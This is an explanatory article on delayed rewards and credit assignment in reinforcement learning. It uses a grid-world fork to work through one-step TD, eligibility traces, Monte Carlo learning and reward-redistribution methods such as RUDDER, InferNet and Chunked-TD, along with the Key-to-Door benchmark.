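# Delayed rewards and wrong credit assignment in reinforcement learning, and the grid-world traps that reveal it

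## What a learner must infer from a late reward

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward, a number it receives in response to what it does. The reward often comes late. A chess program may play forty moves before it receives any reward, which then reflects only whether it won or lost. To improve, it has to work out how much each move contributed to the result, a task called credit assignment. A program that gets this wrong can keep repeating a worse course of action than one it has already tried. Researchers provoke and study this failure in small test environments, often mazes on a grid, where anyone can calculate the best route by hand.

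In *Introduction*, the first chapter of the field's standard textbook, Sutton and Barto (2018) name trial-and-error search and delayed reward as the features that most distinguish reinforcement learning. They also describe the dilemma that trial and error creates. To collect reward, a learner has to repeat actions that have worked before (exploitation), but to find out which actions work, it has to try others (exploration). Delay makes the dilemma harder because a good action can look worthless for many steps before its reward arrives.

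### A fork with two corridors

One example is a maze with a single fork, where both branches are one-way corridors. The left corridor gives a reward of 0.5 (the bait) on the second move, and the right corridor gives a reward of 1 (the goal) on the tenth. There are no other rewards, and a run ends when the learner collects either one.

The learning program is the agent, and everything it interacts with is the environment. At each step the agent is in some state (here, the cell it occupies) and takes an action (here, a move). The environment responds with a new state and a reward, a single number that may be zero. One run from the fork to the end of a corridor is an episode, after which the agent starts again at the fork. The agent's policy gives the probability of taking each available action in each state. For example, one policy goes left at the fork seven times in ten, and another always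 goes right.

Sutton and Barto set out the mathematics of this arrangement in a later chapter, *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. "Markov" means that the state must contain everything about the past that affects the future. The fork meets this condition because the agent's cell determines everything that can still happen.

The agent's objective is the return, the sum of the rewards from now to the end of the episode, with later rewards counting for less:

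G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

R₁ is the reward on the next move, R₂ the reward on the move after that, and so on. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1, and a reward on the k-th move from now is multiplied by γ^(k−1). With γ = 0, only R₁ matters. With γ = 0.99, the bait is worth 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495 from the fork and the goal is worth 0.99⁹, or about 0.914, so going right is correct by a wide margin.

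These two numbers are action values. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following the policy. In general, it depends on what the policy does next. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of picking up a key, which achieves nothing if the policy never goes on to open the door. In the one-way corridors, the agent's actions after the fork can't change the return, so Q(fork, left) = 0.495 and Q(fork, right) ≈ 0.914 under every policy.

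A state's value can differ from its immediate reward. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* describes an agent that moves at random over a five-by-five grid, with γ = 0.9. Any move from square A earns a reward of 10 but takes the agent to the edge of the grid, where it is likely to bump into the boundary and lose a point each time. Any move from square B earns 5 and takes the agent to a better square. The value of A is 8.8, which is less than its immediate reward, while the value of B is 5.3, which is more than its immediate reward. The agent receives rewards directly from the environment but has to estimate values from experience.

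The simplest way to estimate an action's value is to average the returns that followed it, as a Monte Carlo learner does. On the fork, one trip each way gives the exact returns, 0.495 and 0.914, so two episodes are enough to solve the problem. This makes the fork a good test, because if an agent still goes left after long training, something specific has gone wrong. Learning is usually harder in practice. Many learners update the estimate for one step from the estimate for the next (temporal-difference learning), chance and unrelated rewards add noise to their averages, and they change their policy while the estimates are still poor.

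### Minsky's question

Minsky (1961), in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, called this the credit-assignment problem, the name it still has. A game of chess or checkers has a definite criterion of success, but each win involves a vast number of internal decisions. Minsky asked, "How can we assign credit for the success among the multitude of decisions?" If a task involves a million decisions, each could get a millionth of the credit. He argued that this works only when the decisions are largely independent of one another, and that machines whose decisions are that independent can't solve much.

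Minsky's cautionary example was a program by Friedberg that tried to learn how to write programs. It generated random programs of 64 instructions and ran them on tiny tasks, such as computing the logical AND of two bits. After each success, it made the individual instructions of the successful program more likely to appear again. The machine did learn a few extremely simple tasks, but it took roughly a thousand times longer than pure chance would have. An instruction is useful only in combination with others, so the credit for a working program belongs to groups of instructions, but Friedberg's scheme gave it to individual ones. Minsky also put part of the blame on the search, which changed one instruction at a time and so took steps that were too small. Even in this early example, it is therefore difficult to separate the effects of bad credit assignment from those of bad search.

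Minsky favored Allen Newell's remedy, which was to break a task into subgoals and reinforce each one as the program achieved it. Sutton and Barto warn against rewarding subgoals, because a chess program rewarded for taking pieces may find a way to take them even while losing the game. They prefer to put such knowledge into the agent's initial policy or value estimates. Both approaches address the same problem, which is that a win or loss at the end gives very little information about all the moves that led to it.

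Pignatelli and colleagues found that recent definitions of credit assignment all paraphrase Minsky's from six decades ago, though researchers still disagree on the mathematics. Their own definition is estimating, from a finite amount of experience, how much an action influences an outcome. This is a different problem from finding the best policy. They give an example of a small decision problem in which the first action alone determines the result. Every later action is optimal, in the sense that an agent taking it still gets the full return, but none of them contributes to that return. An agent can therefore act optimally and still have a poor account of why it succeeds, which starts to matter when the task changes.

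Arumugam and Griffiths, in *On Temporal Credit Assignment and Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, call credit assignment the defining challenge of reinforcement learning. Other kinds of machine learning also have to generalise from limited data, and bandit problems (repeated one-step choices, like picking among slot machines) also require exploration, but only a learner that acts in sequence has to divide an outcome among its steps. Yet when they reviewed the standard theoretical measures, such as regret (the total return an agent loses by not acting optimally from the start), they found that no step in the analyses explicitly deals with credit. They also object that the classic learning rules commit the fallacy of *post hoc, ergo propter hoc*, "after it, therefore because of it", by crediting whatever came shortly before the reward.

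They propose a measure called misallocation. For a given policy, they measure how many bits of information the state and action at each step carry about the total return. They do the same for the optimal policy and add up the differences over all training episodes. Where several steps carry the same information, they divide it among those steps using Shapley values, a rule from game theory for splitting a team's earnings.

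The fork shows that misallocation misses the simplest case of a bad route, an agent that always takes the wrong corridor. An agent that always goes right gets the same return every time, so no step carries any information about the return. The same is true of an agent that always goes left. The two profiles match, and an agent stuck in the wrong corridor has a misallocation of zero, while one that still tries both corridors does not.

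### Delayed reward and sparse reward

A reward is delayed when it arrives many steps after the action that caused it. A reward is sparse when it is zero almost everywhere, so that few experiences carry any signal. Researchers often conflate the two. Pignatelli and colleagues separate them by sorting the obstacles to credit assignment under three properties of an environment: depth, density and breadth.

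Depth is the number of steps between an influential action and its outcome. It can be large because success needs further work, as when an agent must fetch a key and much later open a door with it. It can also be large because the outcome takes time to appear, while the agent's actions in the meantime make little difference. The fork is an example of this second case, as is the "umbrella problem" that Arumugam and Griffiths describe. In that problem, the agent sees a weather forecast, decides whether to take an umbrella, passes through a long chain of steps in which no decision matters, and finds out at the end whether it stays dry. The learner must ignore the steps in between. This is hard for methods that treat closeness in time as a sign of cause, because they reinforce the last steps before the reward whether or not those steps affected it.

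Density concerns how often actions make a difference. It is low when chance dominates and the agent's choices barely affect what happens next, or when only a rare sequence of actions reaches the goal. Pignatelli and colleagues give a formal measure, which compares the distribution of returns given the state and action with the distribution given the state alone, and averages the difference over the states a policy visits. An environment is "ε-information sparse" if no policy can raise this average above some small ε. They report no agreed diagnostic for delay.

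By this standard, the fork's reward is delayed but not sparse. Most moves give zero reward, but an agent that picks its direction at random reaches the goal in half its episodes, and every episode ends with a reward of some kind. The agent's choice at the fork carries one bit of information about the return.

If each of the nine moves after the fork in the right-hand corridor instead offers two options, one of which ends the episode without a reward, the delay is still ten moves. But a random agent now reaches the goal once in 1,024 episodes on average, and its action value for turning right falls from 0.914 to about 0.002. Going left is better until the agent has learned the rest of the way. An experimenter who saw agents go left in both mazes might blame the delay in both cases, which would be a mistake for the second maze.

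Breadth is the number of different histories that lead to the same outcome. When many routes are equally good, no single decision is essential, so each gets only a little of the credit. This usually makes the task easier, since the agent is more likely to stumble on a good route. But common algorithms stop exploring once they have found a few good routes, so they never learn what the alternatives are worth and adapt badly when the environment changes. The fork avoids this problem because a single decision determines the outcome.

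### Four reasons for going left

Suppose an agent has trained on the original fork for a thousand episodes and goes left nearly every time. Wrong credit assignment is one of four possible explanations.

The agent may never have found the goal. Suppose it happened to go left first, collected the bait, and has preferred left ever since, except that in one episode out of ten it picks a direction at random. It therefore goes right in 5% of episodes. The chance that it has never gone right is 36% after 20 episodes and 0.6% after 100, so this explanation soon becomes implausible on this maze, but it stays plausible for a very long time on the version with nine chances to fail.

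The agent may instead have reached the goal, perhaps often, and credited the wrong choices, which is a failure of credit assignment in the strict sense. Its estimates for the last few cells of the right-hand corridor may be excellent while its estimate for turning right at the fork is still below 0.495.

Discounting can also make left the correct answer, without any change to the maze. The routes are equally good when 0.5γ = γ⁹, or γ⁸ = 0.5, so the break-even point is about γ = 0.917. At γ = 0.95 the goal is still worth more, at 0.630 against 0.475 for the bait. At γ = 0.9 the bait is worth more, at 0.450 against 0.387, and an agent that goes left has learned its task correctly.

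Finally, the reward may fail to express what the designer wanted. A designer who cares about reaching the goal but sets the bait at 1 instead of 0.5 makes going left worth 0.99, against 0.914 for heading to the goal. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* contains a subtler case as an exercise. A robot gets +1 for escaping from a maze and zero at all other times, without discounting, and after a while it stops improving. Every run that ends in escape has a return of exactly 1, however long it takes, so the reward doesn't favor the quick escape the designer wanted.

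Anyone can check the discounting on paper before training starts, and can at least compare the reward with the intended behaviour. It is much harder to tell whether the agent never found the goal or found it and misjudged it. In both cases, the agent goes left and the training record shows few visits to the goal.

Pignatelli and colleagues use the agent's data to separate the job of exploration from that of credit assignment. Exploration has to produce the first successful episode and keep supplying more. The credit assignment method then has to work out from those successes which actions mattered. So a failure counts against credit assignment only if the agent's experience already contains enough successes. In support, they cite studies in which widely used algorithms (A2C, DQN and PPO) made poor use of the successes they had. The algorithms struggled to learn from a handful of isolated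 successes, but did much better when researchers made them revisit those successes more often.

The argument is sound as far as it goes, but it depends on what counts as "enough". Pignatelli and colleagues themselves call the minimum success rate that a method needs a fundamental open question. Without that number, we can't tell why replay helped. The algorithms may have assigned credit badly, or one success in many thousands may be too little for any reasonable method, and replay helped by raising the proportion of successes.

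The agent's own policy also generates its data, which complicates diagnosis. Suppose an agent turns right and reaches the goal three times in its first ten episodes, fails to raise its estimate for turning right, and then turns left for the next 990. It rarely reaches the goal because it assigned credit wrongly in the first ten episodes, but the total of three visits in a thousand episodes looks like poor exploration. The order of the episodes would reveal the cause, as would a control run in which the experimenter supplies the successful episodes directly.

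## How a late reward is passed back to early choices

An agent on the fork can reach the goal dozens of times and still assign almost no value to the turn that leads there. How soon that value rises depends on the rule that passes the reward back from the end of the corridor to the fork. For one-step temporal-difference learning, the simplest such rule, a short calculation gives the exact answer.

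### One step at a time

After each move, the one-step rule adjusts the estimated action value of that move:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

R is the reward for the move, and s′ and a′ are the state and action that come next. The term in brackets is the temporal-difference error, the gap between the old estimate and a fresh one computed from R and the estimate for the next move. The learning rate α is the fraction of that gap the update closes. With α = 0.1, the new estimate is nine tenths of the old one plus one tenth of R + γQ(s′, a′).

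Suppose every estimate starts at zero and an experimenter repeatedly sends the agent down the right-hand corridor, updating each move's estimate as the agent makes that move. On the first pass, only the tenth move earns a reward, so only its estimate changes, from 0 to 0.1. On the second pass, the ninth move's estimate rises to 0.1 × 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.0099 because the move after it now has an estimate above zero. The reward's influence moves back one step per pass and reaches the fork on the tenth pass, when the estimate for turning right becomes 0.1¹⁰ × 0.99⁹, or about 9 × 10⁻¹¹.

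A formula from elementary probability covers the later passes. Let p(j, n) be the chance of at least j successes in n independent trials that each succeed with probability 0.1. If the last trial fails, the earlier n − 1 trials must contain all j successes, and if it succeeds, they need only j − 1. So:

p(j, n) = 0.9 p(j, n − 1) + 0.1 p(j − 1, n − 1)

The update has the same form, because it adds nine tenths of a move's old estimate to one tenth of the discounted estimate for the move after it. After n passes, the j-th move from the end therefore has an estimate of γ^(j−1) × p(j, n). The turn at the fork is the tenth from the end, which gives:

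Q(fork, right) = γ⁹ × (chance of at least 10 successes in n trials)

The maze is deterministic. The formula applies because the reward must cross ten links to reach the fork, and each pass closes only a tenth of the gap at each link.

The bait has to cross only two links, so Q(fork, left) is 0.5γ times the chance of at least two successes. After 20 passes down each corridor, that chance is 0.61 and the estimate for left is about 0.30. Right needs ten successes, which are so unlikely in 20 trials that its estimate is 0.0000065. At a success rate of one in ten, ten successes take about 100 trials. The estimate for right is 0.489 after 99 passes and 0.501 after 100, when it first exceeds the fully learned value of left, 0.495.

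An agent that chooses its own direction takes far longer. If it picks a direction at random in one episode out of ten and goes left in the rest, it makes about 50 passes to the goal in a thousand episodes, and its estimate for turning right is then about 0.02. It needs around 2,000 episodes to make 100 passes, and an agent that stops trying the right-hand corridor never gets there. One trip each way provides enough information to solve this maze, so the low estimate after 50 successes is a failure of credit assignment.

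Changing the order of the updates hardly helps. If the experimenter waits until the end of each episode and updates the last move first, the reward reaches the fork on the first pass, but the estimate for turning right still takes 91 passes to overtake the estimate for turning left. The learning rate is the main limit on speed. With α = 1, the estimate for turning right would be correct after ten passes in forward order, or after one in reverse. But each estimate would then reflect only the latest outcome, which is no use when outcomes vary by chance.

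*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) proves a general version of the first part of this calculation. If all estimates start at zero and the only reward comes at the end, the action i steps before the last one gets its first update at least i episodes after the last action does, and that update is only α^(i+1) times the reward. The paper concludes that the number of updates needed to correct the estimates grows exponentially with the delay. A tiny first update doesn't imply this, because in the fork a corridor twice as long would need only about twice as many passes, around 200. However, the paper makes the exponential claim for paths that vary through chance or exploration, and excludes agents that always travel the same path.

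### Traces and full returns

Eligibility traces carry each error back to many earlier moves at once. Every move leaves a trace of 1, which is multiplied by γλ at each later step. Each new temporal-difference error changes every earlier estimate in proportion to its trace. These rules form the family TD(λ), where λ lies between 0 and 1, and λ = 0 gives the one-step rule.

With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.9, a trace keeps 89.1% of its size at each step. The turn at the fork comes nine steps before the move that reaches the goal, so its trace is still 0.35 when the reward arrives. The first pass therefore raises the estimate for turning right to 0.035, whereas the one-step rule leaves it at zero. An action 50 steps before the last one gets only 0.891⁵⁰, or about 0.3%, of the last action's weight.

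With λ = 1, credit decays only through discounting, and the method becomes Monte Carlo learning, which moves each estimate towards the full return that followed the action. The table compares the three rules on the fork, all with a learning rate of 0.1.

| Rule | Left after 20 passes | Right after 20 passes | Pass on which right first exceeds 0.495 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 0.30 | 0.0000065 | 100th |
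| TD(λ), λ = 0.9 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 16th |
| Monte Carlo | 0.43 | 0.80 | 8th |

Monte Carlo learning wins here because nothing random happens after the turn. In most environments, the return also depends on chance events and on later actions. Arjona-Medina and colleagues write the variance V of the return after an action as a sum:

V(s, a) = Var(R) + γ²(Var[Q(s′, a′)] + E[V(s′, a′)])

Var(R) is the variance of the immediate reward. The next term comes from uncertainty about which state and action follow, and the last is the expected variance of the return from that point on. A one-step learner avoids the last term because it uses a stored estimate in place of the actual later rewards. This introduces bias, since the stored estimate may be wrong for a long time, as it is on the fork.

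A Monte Carlo learner needs more episodes when the reward is random. If the goal gave a reward of 2 or 0 with equal chance instead of always giving 1, it would take about 19 trips to reduce the standard error of the average return to half the gap between the two routes. Arjona-Medina and colleagues proved that a random event late in an episode can also add variance to the estimates for every earlier state that might lead to it. The number of affected states grows exponentially with the delay at first, then linearly once the event affects nearly every state the agent can reach. When they fixed a policy on a grid and varied the delay from 5 to 30 steps, the number of high-variance estimates did grow exponentially.

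### Closeness in time as a stand-in for cause

Both the one-step rule and traces give the most credit to whatever happened last. Suppose the agent can make the final move to the goal by stepping or jumping, with the same outcome, and happens to jump on its first successful trip. With λ = 0.9, the estimate for jumping rises to 0.1 and the estimate for turning right to 0.035, while stepping stays at zero. The agent now prefers jumping for no good reason, and the jump has received almost three times as much credit as the turn, which did affect the outcome. If the turn came 50 steps before the jump, the jump would still get 0.1 but the turn only 0.0003.

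More experience corrects both mistakes. Once the agent has tried stepping often enough, the estimate for stepping catches up with the one for jumping, and the estimate for turning right rises to its true value. Until then, the agent acts on estimates that reflect when things happened more than what they caused.

Learning can fail completely if the most credit goes to the action 50 steps back, even when an engineer knows that each reward arrives exactly 50 steps after its cause. *Demystifying the Recency Heuristic in Temporal-Difference Learning* (Daley, Machado and White, 2024) shows this for rules that update an estimate with a weighted sum of the temporal-difference errors that follow it. The paper also proves that, for a fixed policy, the estimates converge to the correct values if the weights never increase with time, a condition it calls the weak recency heuristic. TD(λ) and all the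 other widely used rules of this kind satisfy this condition.

Their counterexample has two states and no rewards, so both correct values are zero. At each step, the process stays in its current state with probability 0.4 and switches to the other with probability 0.6. The discount factor is 0.9. The learner updates each state's estimate using the second error after a visit and ignores the first. Suppose the estimates are 1 and −1. The expected errors are −1.18 in the first state and +1.18 in the second, and each would push its own state's estimate towards zero. But the delayed rule usually applies the other state's error, because the process usually switches. With a step size of 1, the average update moves the estimates to about 1.21 and −1.21. Further updates push them further apart, so they never converge.

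The weights don't have to fall smoothly, though. Daley and colleagues also tested several weightings with the same guaranteed rate of convergence on a random walk along 19 states, with a reward of −1 at one end and +1 at the other. At large learning rates, reaching further back in time helped. Weights that fell in steps and had a long tail gave lower errors than smoothly decaying weights, while weights cut off after 10 or 20 time steps gave higher errors.

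This explains why recency is still used as a rule of thumb even where it is a poor guide to cause. Temporal-difference learning needs recency to guarantee that it eventually reaches the right values. The guarantee gives little indication of how long that takes, since the one-step rule satisfies it on the fork but needs 100 passes.

### Moving the reward to the step that earned it

Another approach leaves the learning rule alone and changes when the reward arrives. RUDDER, the method that gives the paper by Arjona-Medina and colleagues its title, stands for "return decomposition for delayed rewards". It works in four steps:

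1. The agent plays complete episodes and stores them with their returns.
2. A neural network learns to predict the return of the whole episode at every step, from the states and actions so far. The network is an LSTM, a type that carries a memory from one step to the next.
3. The change in the prediction from one step to the next becomes the new reward for that step.
4. If the last prediction differs from the actual return, the difference becomes a correction at the end of the episode.

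On the fork, a well-trained network predicts a return of 1 as soon as the agent turns right and 0.5 as soon as it turns left. The prediction then stays the same to the end of the corridor. RUDDER, which assumes no discounting, therefore gives the whole reward at the turn and zero for every later move. With a learning rate of 0.1, one pass each way gives estimates of 0.1 for right and 0.05 for left, so the better route already has the higher estimate.

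The new rewards in each episode add up to the old return, so every policy keeps its expected return and the best policies don't change. If the predictions are also perfect, the expected sum of future rewards is zero after every action. The learner can then compare the actions in a state by their average immediate reward alone. Because it has no late reward to pass back, it avoids both the bias that temporal-difference learning is slow to correct and much of the variance of Monte Carlo learning.

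The network could predict the return from a cell near the end of the right-hand corridor, which already shows that the return will be 1, and assign no credit to the turn. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this "explaining away". To counter it, they give the network the differences between successive steps, so that a late input doesn't contain a summary of everything before it. They also train the network to predict the return at every step, which increases its loss if it predicts the return correctly only at the end.

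They tested RUDDER on several artificial tasks, each designed to expose a weakness in another method. One is a grid with a bomb that explodes at the end of the episode. An agent that visits the bomb to defuse it has an even chance of a large reward at the end, but each move towards the bomb costs a little and each move away earns a little. Running away is the bait. RUDDER learned the task significantly faster than Monte Carlo learning, Q-learning with traces and a tree-search method at every delay. (Q-learning is a temporal-difference method that updates towards the value of the best next action.)

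In another task, *The Choice*, only the first action matters, and it earns either a fixed bonus or nothing. The agent then drifts at random between states that add to or subtract from the final reward. These random contributions cancel on average, but they hide the bonus in any single episode. In *Trace-Back*, the agent starts in the middle of a 15-by-15 grid and makes 20 moves. If it goes up and then right, it loses 50 points immediately and gains 150 at the end. Any other opening earns 50 immediately and nothing later. The remaining moves are random. In total, the correct opening is worth 100 points and any other is worth 50. The table gives the average number of episodes each method needed, over 100 trials.

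| Task and delay | RUDDER | Monte Carlo | Q-learning with traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Choice*, 10 steps | 3,520 | 10,921 | 66,141 |
| *The Choice*, 35 steps | 3,850 | 50,464 | 383,422 |
| *Trace-Back*, 10 steps | 1,186 | not run | 44,017 |
| *Trace-Back*, 20 steps | 1,049 | not run | 186,874 |

RUDDER's learning time barely changes with the delay. In Arjona-Medina and colleagues' results on *Trace-Back*, Q-learning's time grew roughly with the square of the delay. Doubling the delay from 6 to 12 steps multiplied the time by 4.5, and doubling it from 10 to 20 multiplied it by 4.2. These figures don't support their description of RUDDER's advantage as exponential, because exponential growth that fits the first doubling would give a factor of about 12 for the second. Some of the growth may not come from the delay, because the experimenters also enlarged the grid, which gave the learner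 more states to visit.

*Trace-Back* excludes Monte Carlo learning, which can solve the task very quickly, because the task compares methods that pass information back from step to step, and Monte Carlo learning doesn't do this. A task that traps one learning rule can be easy for another, so a failure shows a weakness in the rule but is little evidence that the task is hard in general.

The results were more modest on 52 Atari video games, where Arjona-Medina and colleagues added RUDDER to PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method. PPO with RUDDER learned faster on average in 32 games and PPO alone in 20. Final scores were higher with RUDDER in 29 games and without it in 23. The gains were clearest in four games they selected for their delayed rewards, including *Bowling*, where the network moved the reward to the actions that steered the ball into the pins. They warn that RUDDER may not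 help when rewards aren't delayed, since training the network takes extra time.

### Splitting a total into parts

A simpler form of redistribution requires only that the new rewards sum to the episode's return. In *InferNet for Delayed Reinforcement Tasks*, Sanz Ausin, Azizsoltani and colleagues (2021) trained a network to assign a reward to each state-action pair. Its training error for an episode is the squared difference between the total it assigned and the return the agent received. Unlike RUDDER's network, this one has no memory, so the reward for a step depends only on the current state and action.

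InferNet was tested on a grid of 14 by 7 cells. Five cells hold a reward of +1 and four hold −1, always in the same places. The agent starts at the bottom right, can move up, left or down, and has to reach the top left. In the delayed version, it receives nothing until the end, when it gets the sum of the rewards it collected. Q-learning with this delayed reward did no better than an agent moving at random. With the rewards that InferNet inferred, it did as well as an agent that received the original rewards immediately. TD(λ) made some progress with the delayed reward but did better with the inferred ones.

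Q-learning's failure here looks different from its slowness on the fork. If the state is only the agent's cell, it doesn't record what the agent has collected, so the final total depends on information missing from the state. This breaks the Markov condition. Q-learning can learn the average total that arrives with the last move, but it passes that average back to every earlier cell, whether or not the route went through the good cells. More training wouldn't fix this. TD(λ) partly uses the actual return, so a good route can raise the estimates for its own moves, which would explain why TD(λ) did better.

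Inferring rewards takes data. When learning from a fixed set of random episodes, Q-learning needed about 10 episodes with the original rewards and about 150 with the inferred ones. On 40 Atari games with pooled rewards, Sanz Ausin and colleagues report that InferNet beat learning from the delayed total in 32 games and matched or beat learning from the original rewards in eight.

The grid suits InferNet because different routes share cells, so the network can infer which cells hold rewards by comparing totals from overlapping routes. On the fork, the ten moves of the right-hand corridor always occur together, so the network can match every episode's total exactly by assigning the whole reward to the last move instead of the step that earned it. The learner's reward would then be as delayed as before.

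### When the return predictor is wrong

RUDDER gives more information about where the reward belongs, but it depends on the quality of its predictions. Suppose the network has seen few trips to the goal and predicts 0.3 after a right turn and 0.5 after a left turn. Turning right then earns 0.3 immediately, turning left earns 0.5, and the remaining 0.7 for going right is added as a correction at the end of the right-hand corridor. The totals are still correct, so going right is still the best policy, but the redistribution has created a new bait in the larger immediate reward for turning left. A learner that averages only the immediate rewards never adds the 0.7 to its estimate for the right turn, and a learner that uses temporal-difference updates has to carry it back along the corridor one step at a time.

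The network improves as it trains on more trips to the goal, but an agent that prefers left rarely makes them. Arjona-Medina and colleagues partly counter this with a buffer that keeps episodes with surprising returns and replays them more often. They also describe a version of the learner that estimates the remaining future reward and corrects for it. But they say it is difficult to prove that the whole system converges to the best policy, because learning can settle at stable points that aren't optimal.

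Prediction errors can also create rewards at steps that didn't affect the outcome. If the prediction rises from 0.9 to 1.1 and falls back while the agent walks along a corridor, the agent gains 0.2 at one step and loses 0.2 at the next. Arjona-Medina and colleagues chose an LSTM partly for this reason. A network without memory has to predict the return from each state separately, so its errors vary from step to step. An LSTM can store an important event once and keep its prediction steady afterwards, so the errors in successive predictions tend to cancel when the method subtracts one from the other. The researchers still list spurious rewards among the method's limitations.

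### Skipping the predictable stretches

Errors in a learned model do less damage if the model is used only to set how far back the reward is carried, not how much reward each step gets. *Sequence Compression Speeds Up Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramesh, Young and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea in a method called Chunked-TD. The method trains a model to predict what comes next and sets λ at each step to the probability the model gave to what actually happened.

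Along a corridor, the next cell is certain, so λ is close to 1 once the model has learned this. The reward then passes back through the corridor in one pass, as in Monte Carlo learning, and the ten moves on the right of the fork behave like a single long one. Where the next state is hard to predict, λ is low and the learner relies on its stored estimate, which averages over many past outcomes. If the model is so poor that it assigns almost no probability to what happens, the method falls back to the one-step rule, which is slow but still leads toward the correct values.

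Ramesh and colleagues built a task called Chain-and-Split in which neither Monte Carlo learning nor the one-step rule works well. The first of ten actions leads down a chain of 20 steps to a guaranteed reward of 0.01. The other nine all lead to a common state, from which the agent moves at random to one of 101 states with rewards between −1 and 1 that average zero. Monte Carlo learning keeps a separate noisy average for each of these nine actions, and one of them usually looks better than 0.01 by luck. The one-step rule handles the noise correctly because all nine actions share the estimate for the common state, but it takes a long time to carry the reward back along the chain. Chunked-TD uses full returns on the chain and the shared estimate at the split, and quickly ranked the first action highest.

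Chunked-TD can't filter out noise unrelated to the task. In Ramesh and colleagues' Key-to-Door task, the agent must pick up a key on its first move and use it 100 steps later to reach a treasure, while four random switches give small distractor rewards along the way. The switches make every next state hard to predict, so λ stays low throughout. Out of 5,000 episodes, standard Chunked-TD missed the treasure in 2,285 on average, no better than ordinary rules with a fixed λ. When Ramesh and colleagues gave the learner a separate reward and a separate λ for each part of the state, the number fell to 669. That version depends on someone splitting up the reward correctly beforehand, which already solves a good part of the credit assignment problem.

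### Testing for influence and retrieving similar steps

The most direct alternative is to identify which steps the agent's actions affect and give credit only to those. *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (Selvakumar, 2026) tries this in two quite different ways, one for small environments and one for language-model agents.

The small environment is a watch-repair shop. The agent sees one of four brands of watch, decides whether to repair it, and learns the profit 50 steps later, after random transport costs. The method counts how often each part of the state changes after each action. If the rate of change clearly depends on the action, the method treats that part as under the agent's control. It marks the decisions that lead to such changes as "bookmarks", Selvakumar's term. At each bookmark, it averages the full return for each choice, ignoring the parts of the state that change at random.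 In effect, this is Monte Carlo learning that pools more episodes by discarding irrelevant details.

In all 20 runs, the method identified the repair as the only part of the state under the agent's control. It took an average of 1,532 episodes to reach 95% correct decisions, compared with 3,327 for RUDDER. One run took 7,757 episodes, and the other 19 took between 1,196 and 1,221. Fixed settings probably explain much of that narrow range. The method has to try both actions at least 60 times for each brand, which takes at least 480 episodes, and Selvakumar measured success as an average over 750 episodes. The comparison supports the idea that a direct test of influence can beat a learned predictor, but this environment suits the test unusually well. The state has only five parts, the agent can see all of them, and only one decision affects the outcome.

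Such a test isn't practical for a language model that reads free text and writes code. Selvakumar instead used a fixed rule that bookmarks every turn in which the agent calls a tool that changes its environment. At the end of an episode, the method compares the final observation with the text that each bookmarked call returned. It retrieves the six most similar turns and gives them most of the weight in the update, with more weight for closer matches. All other turns keep a small minimum weight. The weights then multiply the episode's single score, which the standard method would apply equally to every word the model wrote.

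Selvakumar trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way on AppWorld, a set of tasks in which an agent writes code to operate simulated apps. At the last training step, the model succeeded in 45.8% of its attempts, compared with 35.4% for the same model trained with equal credit. These rates match 22 and 17 successes out of the 48 attempts logged at that step. With so few attempts and only one training run of each kind, chance could easily explain the difference. The model did better than the equal-credit model on tasks of medium difficulty but worse on the easiest ones, and neither solved any of the hardest.

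Selvakumar presents the result as a demonstration, not as confirmation. The weighting also replaces one proxy for causation with another. A call that returns text similar to the final observation may not have affected the outcome, and the call that determined the outcome may have returned only a single word.

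## How other rewards and chance hide the choice that mattered

On the fork, no other reward arrives between the turn and the goal, so a learner that averages full returns needs only two episodes. In most tasks, other rewards arrive between the decisive action and its outcome. Those that the action doesn't affect are called distractor rewards. They change the return but carry no information about the action. The usual test of whether a learner can cope with them is a task called Key-to-Door.

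### A key, some apples and a door

Hung and colleagues introduced Key-to-Door in 2019, and other researchers have since built many versions, including the version with four random switches, where Chunked-TD struggled. In the usual form, the agent passes through three rooms. The first contains a key, which gives no reward. The second contains apples, which give rewards immediately. The third contains a door, which gives a reward only if the agent picked up the key. The key has no effect on the apples.

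Zheng, Vuorio and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Pairwise Weights for Temporal Credit Assignment*, specify a grid version in full:

| Phase | Map | Duration | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key | 5 × 5 | 15 steps | None |
| Apples | 5 × 9 | 90 steps | Random for each apple, with mean μ and standard deviation σ |
| Door | 3 × 3 | 15 steps | 10, only with the key |

The second room holds between 1 and 20 apples, all equally likely. Each apple gives a reward of μτ with probability 1/τ and nothing otherwise, where τ = σ²/μ² + 1. Raising σ makes the reward noisier without changing its average, μ. The experimenters combined three values of μ with three levels of noise, which gives nine versions of the task. In the middle version, μ and σ are both 5, so τ is 2 and each apple gives either 10 or nothing with equal chance. The agent sees the whole map of its current room and whether it has the key.

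The agent moves from room to room on a fixed schedule, so it gives up no apples by fetching the key first. Fetching the key is therefore correct at any discount factor above zero, which rules out the possibility that an agent skips the key because discounting makes that the better choice.

### What the noise costs

Suppose the key adds exactly 1 to the return, and everything else in the episode gives the return a standard deviation of 10. A learner compares the average return of n episodes with the key to that of n episodes without it. The standard error of the difference is 10 × √(2/n). With n = 50, the standard error is 2, twice the size of the effect, and the key looks harmful 31% of the time. It takes n = 800 to reduce the standard error to 0.5, half the size of the effect, and the key still looks harmful about 2.3% of the time.

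In general, if the choice adds d to the return and the rest has a standard deviation of s, the difference reaches twice its standard error at:

n = 8s²/d²

Doubling the noise therefore quadruples the number of episodes needed. The delay doesn't appear in the formula, so a longer wait makes the problem harder for this learner only if more random reward arrives during it.

The formula assumes that the agent tries both options equally often. An agent that picks up the key in one episode out of ten needs about 4,400 episodes in total for the same precision, compared with 1,600 for an even split.

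In the middle version of Zheng and colleagues' task, an agent that collects every apple gets an average reward of 52.5 from them, with a standard deviation of 33. Most of that variation comes from the number of apples rather than the reward for each one. The door adds 10, so the formula gives 88 episodes of each kind. That is manageable, but it is a minimum for an agent whose behaviour in the other rooms is already fixed. A real agent is still learning to collect apples and reach the door, which adds variation.

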